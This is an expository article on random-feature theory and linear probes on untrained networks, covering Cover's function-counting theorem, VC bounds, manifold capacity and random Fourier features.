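# Random-feature theory and the success of probes on untrained networks

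## What a probe on an untrained network measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network to predict a property of the network's input, such as the part of speech of a word or the position of an object in a picture. Probes score well even on untrained networks, though researchers often take a high score as a sign of what a network has learned. Random-feature theory, a branch of machine learning, describes what a linear fit can achieve on fixed, randomly chosen functions of the input, such as the activity of an untrained network. It offers an explanation for the high scores and predicts when probes should stop scoring well.

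A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights) and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's outputs for a given input are its activations. An untrained network is one whose weights still have the random values that software gave them at the start. For an untrained copy of the language model GPT-2, for example, Tsou, Vargas and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, drew the weights from a narrow bell curve centred on zero. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the error on some task. Freezing a network, trained or not, means keeping its weights unchanged from then on, so that it becomes a fixed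 function from inputs to activations.

### How researchers fit and score a probe

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio introduced the name "probe" and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Like a thermometer, a probe is meant to leave what it measures unchanged, so fitting it changes only the probe's own parameters.

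The experimenter runs a set of labelled inputs through the frozen network, records the activations $h_i$ of one layer for each input, and looks for a list of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that predict the label $y_i$ from $h_i$. For a yes-or-no label the usual method is logistic regression. It turns the weighted sum into a probability, $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The best $w$ and $b$ are those that minimise a loss, which for $n$ labelled examples takes this form in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026):

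$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \alpha \lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum is large when the probe gives confident wrong answers. The last part is the penalty term. It grows with the squared length of $w$ and so discourages large weights that happen to suit the training examples and nothing else. The experimenter sets its strength $\alpha$ by trying several values on a separate set of examples. When the label is a number rather than a category, ridge regression does the same job with squared errors:

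$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - w\cdot h_i - b)^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Both problems are convex, meaning that they have no false minima in which the fitting procedure could get stuck.

A probe is scored only on held-out examples, which were not used to fit it. A held-out example may still not be entirely new if it comes from the same source as a training example. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave language models engineering drawings as text and fitted probes to predict how pairs of shapes in a drawing relate to each other (parallel, tangent and so on). They kept all pairs from one drawing on the same side of the split between training and held-out examples, because the probe could otherwise have scored better by being tested on drawings used to fit it.

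For categories the simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the probe gets right. It needs a point of comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, imagined a performance of 87.8 and asked whether that was high or low. If nine sentences in ten are grammatical, a rule that answers "grammatical" every time already scores 90%, and this majority-class baseline is the least that a probe has to beat. Where classes differ in size some researchers prefer macro-F1, which averages a score over the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. For numerical labels the usual score is the share of variance explained,

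$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the mean label. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that always answers with the mean gets 0. Decodability is the accuracy, or the share of variance explained, that a probe reaches on held-out examples.

A probe can do almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) predicted the drug-likeness of molecules with an $R^2$ of 0.586 from a network trained to design molecules and 0.581 from an untrained network of the same architecture.

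### Four claims that one score is used to support

On its own, the probe score of 0.586 would have looked like evidence of chemical knowledge. Whether it is such evidence depends on the claim. Researchers have used probe scores to argue that a label can be decoded from the activations, that the network represents it, that the network learned to represent it, and that the network uses it.

A good score on held-out examples directly shows that a feature is decodable, but only in the setting where it was measured. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) defines decodability for one model, one layer, one feature and one distribution of inputs. The feature is decodable if some linear map from the activations predicts it with an expected error below a stated tolerance. The result can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. In work the survey reviews, probes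 on a network trained on the board game Othello distinguished black pieces from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. The result also depends on the inputs. If a red mug was the only target object in a robot's training examples, a probe for the target's position may just track the red mug, and held-out examples of the same kind would not expose the error. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) therefore calls success on such examples "weak decodability".

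If a label is decodable, the activations contain information about it, but so does the original input. Processing a signal can never add information about its source, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence did. Layers differ in whether a weighted sum can extract that information. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a picture of a lion beside a page of hexadecimal code for an image. The code contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

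Representation is a stronger notion, but there is no agreement on how much stronger. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), a work of philosophy, proposes four conditions that are together sufficient. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, if the system can exploit that information, if doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and if the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink in stock at the printing works, but nobody uses that information to navigate, so on this account the map does not represent it. A probe score bears only on the first condition. Yetman does not insist that all four are necessary, so a state that fails some of them might still represent the feature. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen,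 Internò and Klindt, 2026) proposes a geometric standard, reserving the term "linear world model" for networks in which the probed quantities account for most of the variance of the activations. A perfectly decodable label can fail this standard because it may account for very little of that variance.

To say that a network learned to represent something is to say that training put the representation there. Supporting that claim requires comparing the probe's score with what it would have been without training. In the experiment on engineering drawings, Liang and colleagues probed eight trained language models for two kinds of label, and macro-F1 was about 0.7 for both. Training accounted for 0.174 to 0.220 of the 0.7 when the label was the relation between two shapes, but only 0.041 to 0.051 when it was whether a whole drawing has too few constraints, too many or just enough.

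Finally, whether a network uses decodable information depends on what the layers after the probed one do with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. To test for use, researchers remove or alter the decodable direction and check whether the output changes to match. Probes can also score far higher than the model's own answers. When Liang and colleagues asked the language models to name the relation between two shapes, the models scored between 0.028 and 0.344, while probes on the same pairs scored between 0.683 and 0.725. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap early in training. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of the language model Pythia-1B preferred "is" to "are". The same activations gave "are" once the researchers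 replaced the model's output layer with the one from the end of training.

An untrained network has learned nothing, so the claim about learning is false. It also has no competent behaviour for its activations to contribute to. A high probe score can therefore support only one of the four claims, decodability, which makes untrained networks a good place to study that claim.

### Why probing an untrained network is random-feature learning

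Call the probed activations $\varphi_1(x), \dots, \varphi_N(x)$, where $x$ is the input. Each is a fixed function of the input once the weights are frozen. In a network with a single layer, for instance, the activation of unit $j$ might be

$$\varphi_j(x) = \max(0,\; a_j \cdot x + c_j),$$

with $a_j$ and $c_j$ drawn at random and never adjusted. The probe predicts the label with $w_1\varphi_1(x) + \dots + w_N\varphi_N(x) + b$, and the experimenter fits only $w$ and $b$.

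This also fully describes learning with random features, which draws the parameters of some nonlinear functions at random, keeps the functions fixed, and fits a linear combination of them to labelled examples. In random-feature learning, the linear fit is the end product and takes less computation than training a whole network, whereas interpretability researchers use it as a measuring instrument. The computation is the same, and Tsou and colleagues describe random feature classification as "a form of linear probing on a random initialization of weights". Any theorem about the error of a random-feature model therefore also applies to the score of a probe on the corresponding untrained network.

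The simplest random-feature theorems assume that each feature is drawn independently, but the units in a deep network all build on the same earlier layers, so extending the theory to deep networks takes extra work. An untrained network's weights are random, but people chose its architecture, and layers arranged to suit pictures or molecules can make the features useful before training.

Three quantities recur throughout the theory: the number of labelled examples available to fit the probe ($n$), the number of features the probe takes as input, or width ($N$), and the dimension of the network's input ($d$). In one experiment in *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022), untrained image networks turned each photograph of about 150,000 numbers ($d$) into 4,096 activations ($N$), and the linear classifier had about 1.2 million labelled photographs to learn from ($n$).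 Tsou and colleagues, by contrast, fitted their probe on GPT-2 to 300 tweets.

### Three sources of a high score

An untrained network's weights are chosen at random, independently of the label, so a probe's performance on it must come from the input, the architecture and the $n$ labelled examples. These can produce a high score in at least three ways.

The least interesting explanation is linear pass-through, in which the label was already linearly readable from the input and the information survives in the activations. Suppose that a layer only multiplies the input by a random weight matrix, $h = Ax$, and that $N$ is at least $d$. With continuous random weights, the columns of $A$ are almost surely linearly independent, so the multiplication loses no information. A probe with weights $w = A(A^\top A)^{-1}v$ then recovers any weighted sum $v \cdot x$ of the inputs exactly, since $w \cdot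 h = v \cdot x$. Nonlinear layers usually make the recovery approximate, but many modern networks add each layer's input back to its output, which helps preserve the original signal. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, gives an example with integers written in base 8, where a number's remainder after division by 16 depends only on its last two digits. Probes recovered the remainder with an accuracy of 1.000 from the raw digits, from an untrained network and from a trained one. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) likewise attributes the modest above-chance scores of random-weight copies of language models to the survival of similarities between the input vectors for words.

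Random units can also compute new nonlinear functions of the input, some of which happen to be useful. Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and let the label be their product. No weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives the right sign in all four cases. But two ReLU units suffice:

$$\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, -x_1 - x_2) - 1 = x_1 x_2.$$

A random draw will not produce exactly these weights, but with enough random units, some linear combination of those units comes close. Alain and Bengio saw this effect on handwritten digits. The error of their probes on an untrained network fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU. On the photographs described above, accuracy over 1,000 classes was 3.4% from the raw pixels and 10.3% from the random activations, although the architecture's pooling of neighbouring regions may explain part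 of that gain.

A probe's accuracy on a single label can come partly from the raw input, partly from the random layers and partly from training. Gomezjurado Gonzalez also probed for the leading digit of the result of an arithmetic step that halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. This leading digit depends on several input digits together. Accuracy was 0.607 from the raw digits, 0.852 from the untrained network and 0.995 from the trained one. On a rough accounting, the random layers added 0.245 and training added another 0.143.

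The remaining source is memorisation of individual items by the probe itself. An untrained language model assigns each word or number its own random vector. These vectors are easy to tell apart, so a probe with enough examples can learn a separate value for each one, as in a lookup table. One of the tasks on which He and colleagues probed Pythia was to tell which of two numbers in a prompt is greater. In principle, a probe could do this on an untrained network by learning a value for each number and comparing the two, provided that the activations distinguish the first number from the second. Holding out pairs of numbers does not prevent this, because the numbers in a new pair have already appeared in other pairs. The same problem arises with words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can do well by memorising word identities,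 and that researchers therefore introduced control tasks, which give every word a random label and measure how well the probe learns those labels. Memorisation does not help with a word or number that was missing from the probe's training examples.

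## Cover's theorem: how many labellings a hyperplane can separate

How much a probe can memorise depends mainly on the number of labelled examples, $n$, and the number of input features, $N$. Thomas Cover worked out the relation in 1965, in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition*. He counted the ways of dividing $n$ points into two classes that a linear classifier can reproduce without error.

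Each example's activations are the coordinates of a point in $N$-dimensional space. A labelling assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to each of the $n$ points, so there are $2^n$ labellings. A linear classifier divides the space with a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. A labelling is separable if some hyperplane has all the $+1$ points on one side and all the $-1$ points on the other. Cover's basic count is for hyperplanes through the origin. A probe's offset $b$ means the hyperplane need not pass through the origin. Including an offset is equivalent to adding a feature that always equals 1, so $N+1$ replaces $N$ in the count.

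The count holds for points in general position, which means that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent: none is a weighted sum of the others. In the plane, this rules out two points on the same line through the origin. The condition is mild. Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning theory of structured data*, note that points drawn independently from a continuous distribution over the whole space satisfy it with probability 1. Cover's theorem is that the number of separable labellings is then

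$$C(n,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{n-1}{k},$$

where $\binom{n-1}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things out of $n-1$. Beyond general position, it makes no difference where the points lie.

### Deriving the count by adding one point at a time

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation that adds one point to a set of $n$ points and considers any separable labelling of the original $n$. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, tilting it slightly can put that point on either side while the others stay on their own sides, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise, the new point falls on the same side of every separating hyperplane, and the labelling extends in only one way.

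The total for $n+1$ points is therefore $C(n,N)$ plus the number of labellings that a hyperplane through the new point can separate. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom from $w$. The problem becomes that of separating the $n$ old points in $N-1$ dimensions, and so

$$C(n+1,N) = C(n,N) + C(n,N-1).$$

The boundary conditions are $C(n,0)=0$ and, because a single point has two labellings, $C(1,N)=2$ for every $N\geq 1$. The recursion is the addition rule that generates Pascal's triangle, which is why binomial coefficients appear in the answer.

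For the four corners of a square, with an offset, $N=3$ and $n=4$, so the formula gives $2(1+3+3)=14$ separable labellings out of 16. The two inseparable labellings are the product $x_1x_2$ from the previous section, known as XOR, and its opposite.

### The threshold at twice the number of features

Dividing by $2^n$ gives the share of labellings that are separable:

$$\frac{C(n,N)}{2^n} = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

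This is also the probability that $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin produce at most $N-1$ heads. When $n$ is no larger than $N$, that is certain, so every labelling is separable. When $n=2N$, there are $2N-1$ tosses, so either heads or tails, but not both, comes up at most $N-1$ times. The two cases are equally likely, so exactly half of the labellings are separable. The number of heads rarely differs from $n/2$ by more than a few multiples of $\sqrt{n}/2$, so when $N$ is large, the separable fraction drops steeply from nearly one to nearly zero as $n$ increases. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, use the term separation capacity for the largest $n$ at which at least half the labellings are separable for almost every set of $n$ points. Under general position it equals $2N$.

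The standard version of the language model BERT has 768 activations per word in each layer. With $N=768$, about 99.99% of labellings are separable at $n=1{,}400$, half at $n=1{,}536$ and fewer than 1 in 10,000 at $n=1{,}700$. Cover counted only labellings that a hyperplane separates perfectly. A probe trained on somewhat more than $2N$ examples can still fit most of the labels in a random labelling.

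Probing experiments often use far fewer examples than the threshold. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) probed LLaMA-2-13B, a language model with 5,120 activations per layer. The inputs were 1,500 plain and 1,500 negated statements about the locations of cities, some true and some false, from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Marks fitted the probes to 80% of each set, or 2,400 statements in total. That is less than half of $N$, so if the activations are in general position, a hyperplane can separate all $2^{2400}$ labellings of those statements, including random ones. A perfect fit to the 2,400 statements would therefore be no evidence that the activations are related to truth.

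The untrained image networks of the previous section were at the other extreme, with 4,096 features and about 1.2 million labelled photographs. A hyperplane can separate practically no random division of those photographs into two classes. If a probe did separate two real classes, the labels would have to be related to the features, although the relation might come from the pixels or the architecture.

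### When activations are not in general position

Cover's formula overcounts the separable labellings of a cube's corners because the corners are not in general position. The four corners on each face lie in a plane, so they are linearly dependent once the constant feature is included. With an offset, $N=4$, and the formula gives 128 separable labellings of the eight corners out of 256, but the true number is 104. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, prove bounds for such cases. Let $r$ be the rank of the activations, which is the number of dimensions they span, and let $s$ be the largest number such that any $s$ of the points are linearly independent. If $0<s<r$, the number of separable labellings lies between $C(n,s)$ and $C(n,r)$. For the cube, $s=3$ and $r=4$, so the bounds are 58 and 128.

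Since the upper bound depends on the rank, merely adding units need not help. Suppose that the purely linear layer $h=Ax$ from the previous section expands 100 input numbers into 1,000 activations. For any probe weights,

$$w\cdot Ax = (A^\top w)\cdot x,$$

so a hyperplane that separates the activations corresponds to one that already separated the inputs. The activations span at most 100 dimensions, and the threshold stays at 200 examples or lower instead of rising to 2,000.

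A nonlinearity such as ReLU or tanh removes this limit. Pastore and colleagues point out that random weights followed by such a function will normally put the activations in general position in all $N$ dimensions. Squaring only raises the limit. If every unit squares its weighted sum of 100 inputs, each activation is a combination of the 5,050 products $x_ix_j$, so units beyond the 5,050th add no new dimensions. Häberle and Bölcskei therefore recommend nonlinearities that are not polynomials in their study of scattering networks, which are convolutional networks with fixed filters. They also found that pooling, which merges neighbouring activations, generally lowers the separation capacity.

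Real inputs often vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates, but this alone does not keep the number of separable labellings low. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve but spans two dimensions. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, the separation capacity depends on how many dimensions each component of the data spans after the feature map, and a curved component can span many more dimensions than it has degrees of freedom. A random nonlinear layer can introduce this curvature.

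Repeated words are a more serious complication for language models. If an embedding layer gives every occurrence of a word the same vector, then 10,000 occurrences of 800 different words are only 800 distinct points. Duplicates add no separable labellings, so with $N=768$ the number is $C(800,768)$. Since 800 is far below the threshold of $2N=1{,}536$, a hyperplane can separate nearly all labellings that assign one label per word. A linguistic label such as part of speech mostly follows the word, so the relevant sample size is closer to the number of different words, and control tasks exploit this. Putting $n=10{,}000$ into Cover's formula would suggest that the probe was well past the threshold, but almost all labellings of 10,000 occurrences give different labels to copies of the same word.

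Exact copies are rare because models such as BERT also encode a word's position. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou et al., 2020) reports that only 0.032% of pairs in its part-of-speech data had identical vectors in BERT's embedding layer but different labels. No probe on that layer can classify both members of such a pair correctly. For labels that depend mainly on the word, though, a probe needs little more than the word's identity. The same paper cites an accuracy of 77.39% for a rule that gives each word its most frequent semantic tag, regardless of context.

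### Why separating a sample does not settle new cases

Cover also asked when a separated sample determines the label of a new point. The new point is ambiguous if separating hyperplanes exist that put it on either side, and by the argument used for the recursion this happens exactly when one of them can pass through it. For a separable labelling chosen at random, the probability of ambiguity is therefore $C(n,N-1)/C(n,N)$. When $N$ is large, this ratio is close to 1 for all $n$ up to $2N$, and beyond that it approaches

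$$\frac{1}{n/N-1}.$$

At three examples per feature, half of new points are still ambiguous, and reducing that share to a tenth takes eleven examples per feature. The probes on LLaMA-2-13B would need 56,320 statements to reach that level. With 2,400 statements in general position, hyperplanes that fit the sample perfectly can give any new statement either label, as long as its activations are in general position with the rest.

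The fitting procedure still selects one hyperplane, which may reflect chance patterns in the sample. Marks repeated the experiment on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, and some probes scored below 50% on held-out statements, probably because the training and held-out statements came from one fixed pool. If the pool has equal numbers of true and false statements about India, and more of the true ones land in the training set, a probe can learn to answer "true" whenever India appears, but most of the held-out statements about India will then be false. Scores far below 50% did not recur with 10,000 inputs built from generated text, although this is still below the threshold of 10,240.

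Whole networks show a similar freedom. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained convolutional networks from different random starting weights on the same images with the same random labels. The networks gave different predictions on unseen images, unlike networks that had learned to generalise.

Statistical learning theory measures this freedom with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points for which some arrangement makes every labelling separable. For hyperplanes through the origin it is $N$, half the separation capacity, because it requires all labellings and not just half of them. A classical bound holds for any classifier from a class with VC dimension $D$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on the $n$ training examples by at most

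$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(D\ln\frac{2en}{D}+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)}.$$

With $D=768$ and $\delta=0.05$, guaranteeing a gap of at most ten percentage points takes about 6.6 million examples. Pastore and colleagues say such bounds are often too loose for practical use, since they must hold for every distribution of inputs and labels. Real labels tend to agree on similar inputs, and a probe can generalise from far fewer examples. A properly separate held-out set measures the error directly, so the bound is not needed.

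Part of what the VC dimension leaves out is the margin, the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest point. Cover's count includes labellings that a hyperplane separates by a hair's breadth. Suppose instead that a margin of at least $\gamma$ is required, that all points lie within distance $R$ of the origin, and that every labelling of $n$ points meets the requirement. Then for each labelling there is a weight vector $u$ of length 1 with $y_i\,u\cdot h_i\geq\gamma$ for every point. Adding these inequalities gives

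$$n\gamma \;\leq\; u\cdot\sum_i y_ih_i \;\leq\; \Big\lVert\sum_i y_ih_i\Big\rVert .$$

For labels chosen by coin toss, the average squared length of the sum on the right is at most $nR^2$, because the cross terms cancel. At least one labelling must therefore have a sum no longer than $\sqrt{n}R$, and so

$$n\leq \frac{R^2}{\gamma^2}.$$

The number of features no longer appears, so a probe with thousands of features can have little room for memorisation if it must keep a wide margin. The penalty on $\lVert w\rVert^2$ in the usual fitting procedure favours wide margins. It also discourages giving different labels to two occurrences of a word that have almost identical activations, even where Cover's theorem allows it.

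### From single points to whole classes

Probes usually deal with classes, such as all photographs of dogs, whose members share a label. In the 1980s, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner used statistical mechanics to rederive Cover's threshold of two random points per feature. *Linear readout of object manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2016) extended her analysis from points to object manifolds, where each manifold is the set of all activations that one object or class produces as conditions such as position and lighting vary. The manifold capacity is the critical ratio $P/N$, where $P$ is the number of manifolds a hyperplane can separate in $N$ dimensions when each whole manifold receives a random label.

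Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, give three limiting cases. If each manifold shrinks to a single point, the capacity is 2, as in Cover's theorem. If each consists of $M$ unrelated points, there are $MP$ points to separate, and the capacity is $2/M$. If each fills an unbounded flat subspace of $D$ dimensions, the capacity is $1/(D+\tfrac12)$. This last value follows from Cover's threshold. The separating hyperplane cannot cut across any of the $P$ subspaces, which uses up $PD$ of the $N$ dimensions, and the remaining $N-PD$ dimensions can separate $2(N-PD)$ points. Setting $2(N-PD)=P$ gives $P/N=2/(2D+1)$. Between these extremes, classes are easier to separate when their manifolds are small and have few dimensions.

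Cohen and colleagues measured the capacity of AlexNet, an image classifier, on sets of 50 object classes. In the trained network, the effective dimension of the class manifolds fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and their radius relative to the distance between their centres fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Capacity at the pixels was the same as for random points, and it rose to about ten times that level in the last layers. An untrained copy with random weights showed very little improvement at any depth, and the researchers attributed that small improvement to the architecture.

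A probe on the untrained copy could still succeed. AlexNet's last feature layer has 4,096 units, enough to separate up to about 8,192 points in general position under a typical labelling. Fifty classes of 100 images make 5,000 points, so a hyperplane could separate them even if the images were shuffled among the classes. Manifold capacity distinguishes trained from untrained networks because it depends on how few dimensions are enough for separation. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the measure to two classes, the usual case for a probe. The capacity is then $2/N^*$, where $N^*$ is the smallest number of random dimensions that allows linear separation.

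In language models, the difference between trained and untrained networks depends on whether the input includes the target word. Mamou and colleagues found that when BERT's input included the word, an untrained copy already had above-minimum capacity in its embedding layer, and capacity stayed the same through the random layers that followed. When a placeholder replaced the word, capacity fell from layer to layer in the untrained copy, but in the trained model it rose for words and for most linguistic categories. The untrained network could pass on the identity of a visible word but could not infer a hidden word from its context.

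Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, that when a two-layer network with random initial weights is trained for a single step, its capacity increases with the size of the step, and its accuracy increases with capacity. They also found that recurrent networks whose initial weight matrices had low rank started with lower capacity than those with high-rank matrices, but reached about the same capacity after training. Training therefore added more capacity to the low-rank networks, a difference that measuring capacity only after training would have missed.

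Chou and colleagues trained networks on the ten image classes of CIFAR-10, then fitted probes for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy rose as training changed the features more strongly, but dropped sharply when the change was too strong. Accuracy on the original ten classes did not show the same drop.

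## Random kitchen sinks and extreme learning machines

Cover's theorem treats all labellings alike, but a probe has to predict one particular label on new inputs. Whether random features allow this depends on how they respond to the input. The idea of wiring features at random goes back to the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, whose *The Perceptron* (1958) proposed a model of the brain on the assumption that the most important networks are largely random at birth. In its simplest form, the model had a retina of on-off points and a set of association units, each with excitatory and inhibitory connections from randomly scattered points. A unit fired if its excitatory inputs exceeded its inhibitory ones by at least a set threshold. Learning changed each unit's "value", the strength of the impulses it sent on, but not the random connections.

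The modern form of the construction is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. The letters differ from those in the earlier formulas for probes: here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the random parameters, and the fitted coefficients $a_i$ are the probe's weights. A probe usually adds an offset $c$ to the sum.

### XOR with three random units

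XOR, the label $x_1x_2$ on inputs of $\pm1$, is the smallest example of what a random layer can add. No line separates its two classes. The values of $v_1x_1+v_2x_2+c$ at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ add up to $2c$, and so do its values at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so it can't be positive on the first pair and negative on the second.

Three ReLU units without biases might have the randomly drawn weights $(1.5, 1.1)$, $(-0.3, 0.7)$ and $(-0.6, -0.9)$. On the input $(1,-1)$, their weighted sums are $0.4$, $-1.0$ and $0.3$, and ReLU replaces the negative one with zero. The activations $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ on all four inputs are as follows.

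| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_1+h_2+2h_3-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| $(-1,-1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| $(1,-1)$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | −1 |
| $(-1,1)$ | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1 |

The last column is the fitted function, which reproduces XOR exactly. Its three coefficients and offset solve four linear equations, one for each input.

Most other draws would also have worked. Without a bias, a unit's weighted sums on opposite corners of the square differ only in sign, so each unit is active on exactly one corner of each diagonal. This gives four possible pairs of active corners, which are equally likely if all the weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Apart from coincidences of probability zero, the draw fails only if all three units are active on the same pair, because the other two corners then both give three zeros although their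 labels differ. This happens with probability $4\times(1/4)^3=1/16$, so fifteen draws in sixteen make XOR separable. With only two units, about one draw in five works.

### Why random features converge on a kernel

With many units, solving for individual coefficients is less informative than asking which inputs the features treat as similar. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the list of all $N$ features of an input. In ridge regression, any part of the coefficient vector that is perpendicular to the feature vectors of the $n$ examples leaves the fit unchanged and only adds to the penalty. The best coefficient vector is therefore a weighted sum of those feature vectors, and, leaving the offset aside, the prediction has the form

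$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\beta_j\,\varphi(x_j)\cdot\varphi(x).$$

The features matter only through their inner product $k(x,y)=\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(y)$, called the kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs. Rosenblatt had already analysed a closely related quantity, the probability that an association unit active on one stimulus is also active on another. Multiplying this probability by the share of units active on the first stimulus gives the share active on both, which for on-off units is the inner product divided by $N$.

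Kernel methods such as the support vector machine start from a chosen kernel and never compute its corresponding features. They generally need the similarities between all pairs of examples, and training on half a million examples could take days in 2007. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht (2007) avoided this pairwise computation by designing random features whose inner products approximate the chosen kernel and fitting an ordinary linear model to them.

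Their best-known design, random Fourier features, uses cosines:

$$\varphi_i(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}}\,\cos(w_i\cdot x+b_i),$$

with $b_i$ drawn evenly from the range 0 to $2\pi$ and $w_i$ from a distribution $p$ that depends on the kernel. Apart from the factor $1/N$, one unit contributes to the inner product

$$2\cos(w\cdot x+b)\cos(w\cdot y+b)=\cos\big(w\cdot(x-y)\big)+\cos\big(w\cdot(x+y)+2b\big).$$

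Averaging over $b$ removes the last term. Averaging the remaining term over $w$ gives the Fourier transform of $p$, which depends only on $x-y$. By Bochner's theorem, every continuous kernel that depends only on $x-y$ and satisfies $k(x,x)=1$ is the Fourier transform of some probability distribution $p$. For the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2}$, $p$ is the standard normal distribution.

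The inner product of two feature vectors is an average of $N$ independent random terms whose expected value is $k(x,y)$, so it converges quickly on the kernel as $N$ grows. Rahimi and Recht also used a version that pairs each cosine with a sine, which makes the unwanted term cancel without averaging. With $N$ random vectors $w_i$ in this version, the probability that the error for a given pair of inputs is $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-N\varepsilon^2/2}$. About 1,060 random vectors therefore keep the error below 0.1 with 99% probability. The number needed to guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ for all pairs in a bounded region is roughly proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$ and does not depend on the number of examples.

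In Rahimi and Recht's experiments, accuracy depended on how well the random features suited the task. On Adult, which has 32,000 examples, 500 random vectors gave an error of 14.9% in 9 seconds, compared with 15.1% in 7 minutes for a support vector machine. On Forest Cover, which has 522,000 examples, even 5,000 random vectors gave an error of 11.6%, while a support vector machine reached 2.2% in 44 hours. A second kind of random feature, which divides the input space with randomly placed grids and records the cell each input falls into, also reached 2.2%, in 25 minutes. Rahimi and Recht attributed the difference to the way the grids preserve which inputs are close together, an advantage on tasks that require memorisation.

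Each kernel has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of all weighted sums of similarities to chosen points, $\sum_j\beta_j k(x_j,x)$, and the limits of such sums. The norm of a function in this space is the length of the shortest coefficient vector that produces it from the kernel's features. A ridge penalty favours functions with a small norm. For the Gaussian kernel these are smooth functions, while functions that oscillate rapidly have a large norm or lie outside the space.

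### The kitchen-sink error bound

A good approximation to a kernel does not by itself guarantee good predictions. Rahimi and Recht (2008), in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, bounded the prediction error directly, for any nonlinear features with values between $-1$ and $1$. The procedure draws the parameters $w_1,\dots,w_N$ of the features independently from a distribution $p$, and then fits the coefficients to $n$ examples under the restriction that none exceeds $C/N$ in size. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the expected loss on new examples exceeds the lowest loss attainable in a certain class of functions by at most a constant times

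$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)LC\sqrt{\log\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where $L$ measures how steeply the loss changes with the prediction. The class contains the functions

$$f(x)=\int\alpha(w)\,\varphi(x;w)\,dw\quad\text{with}\quad|\alpha(w)|\le C\,p(w).$$

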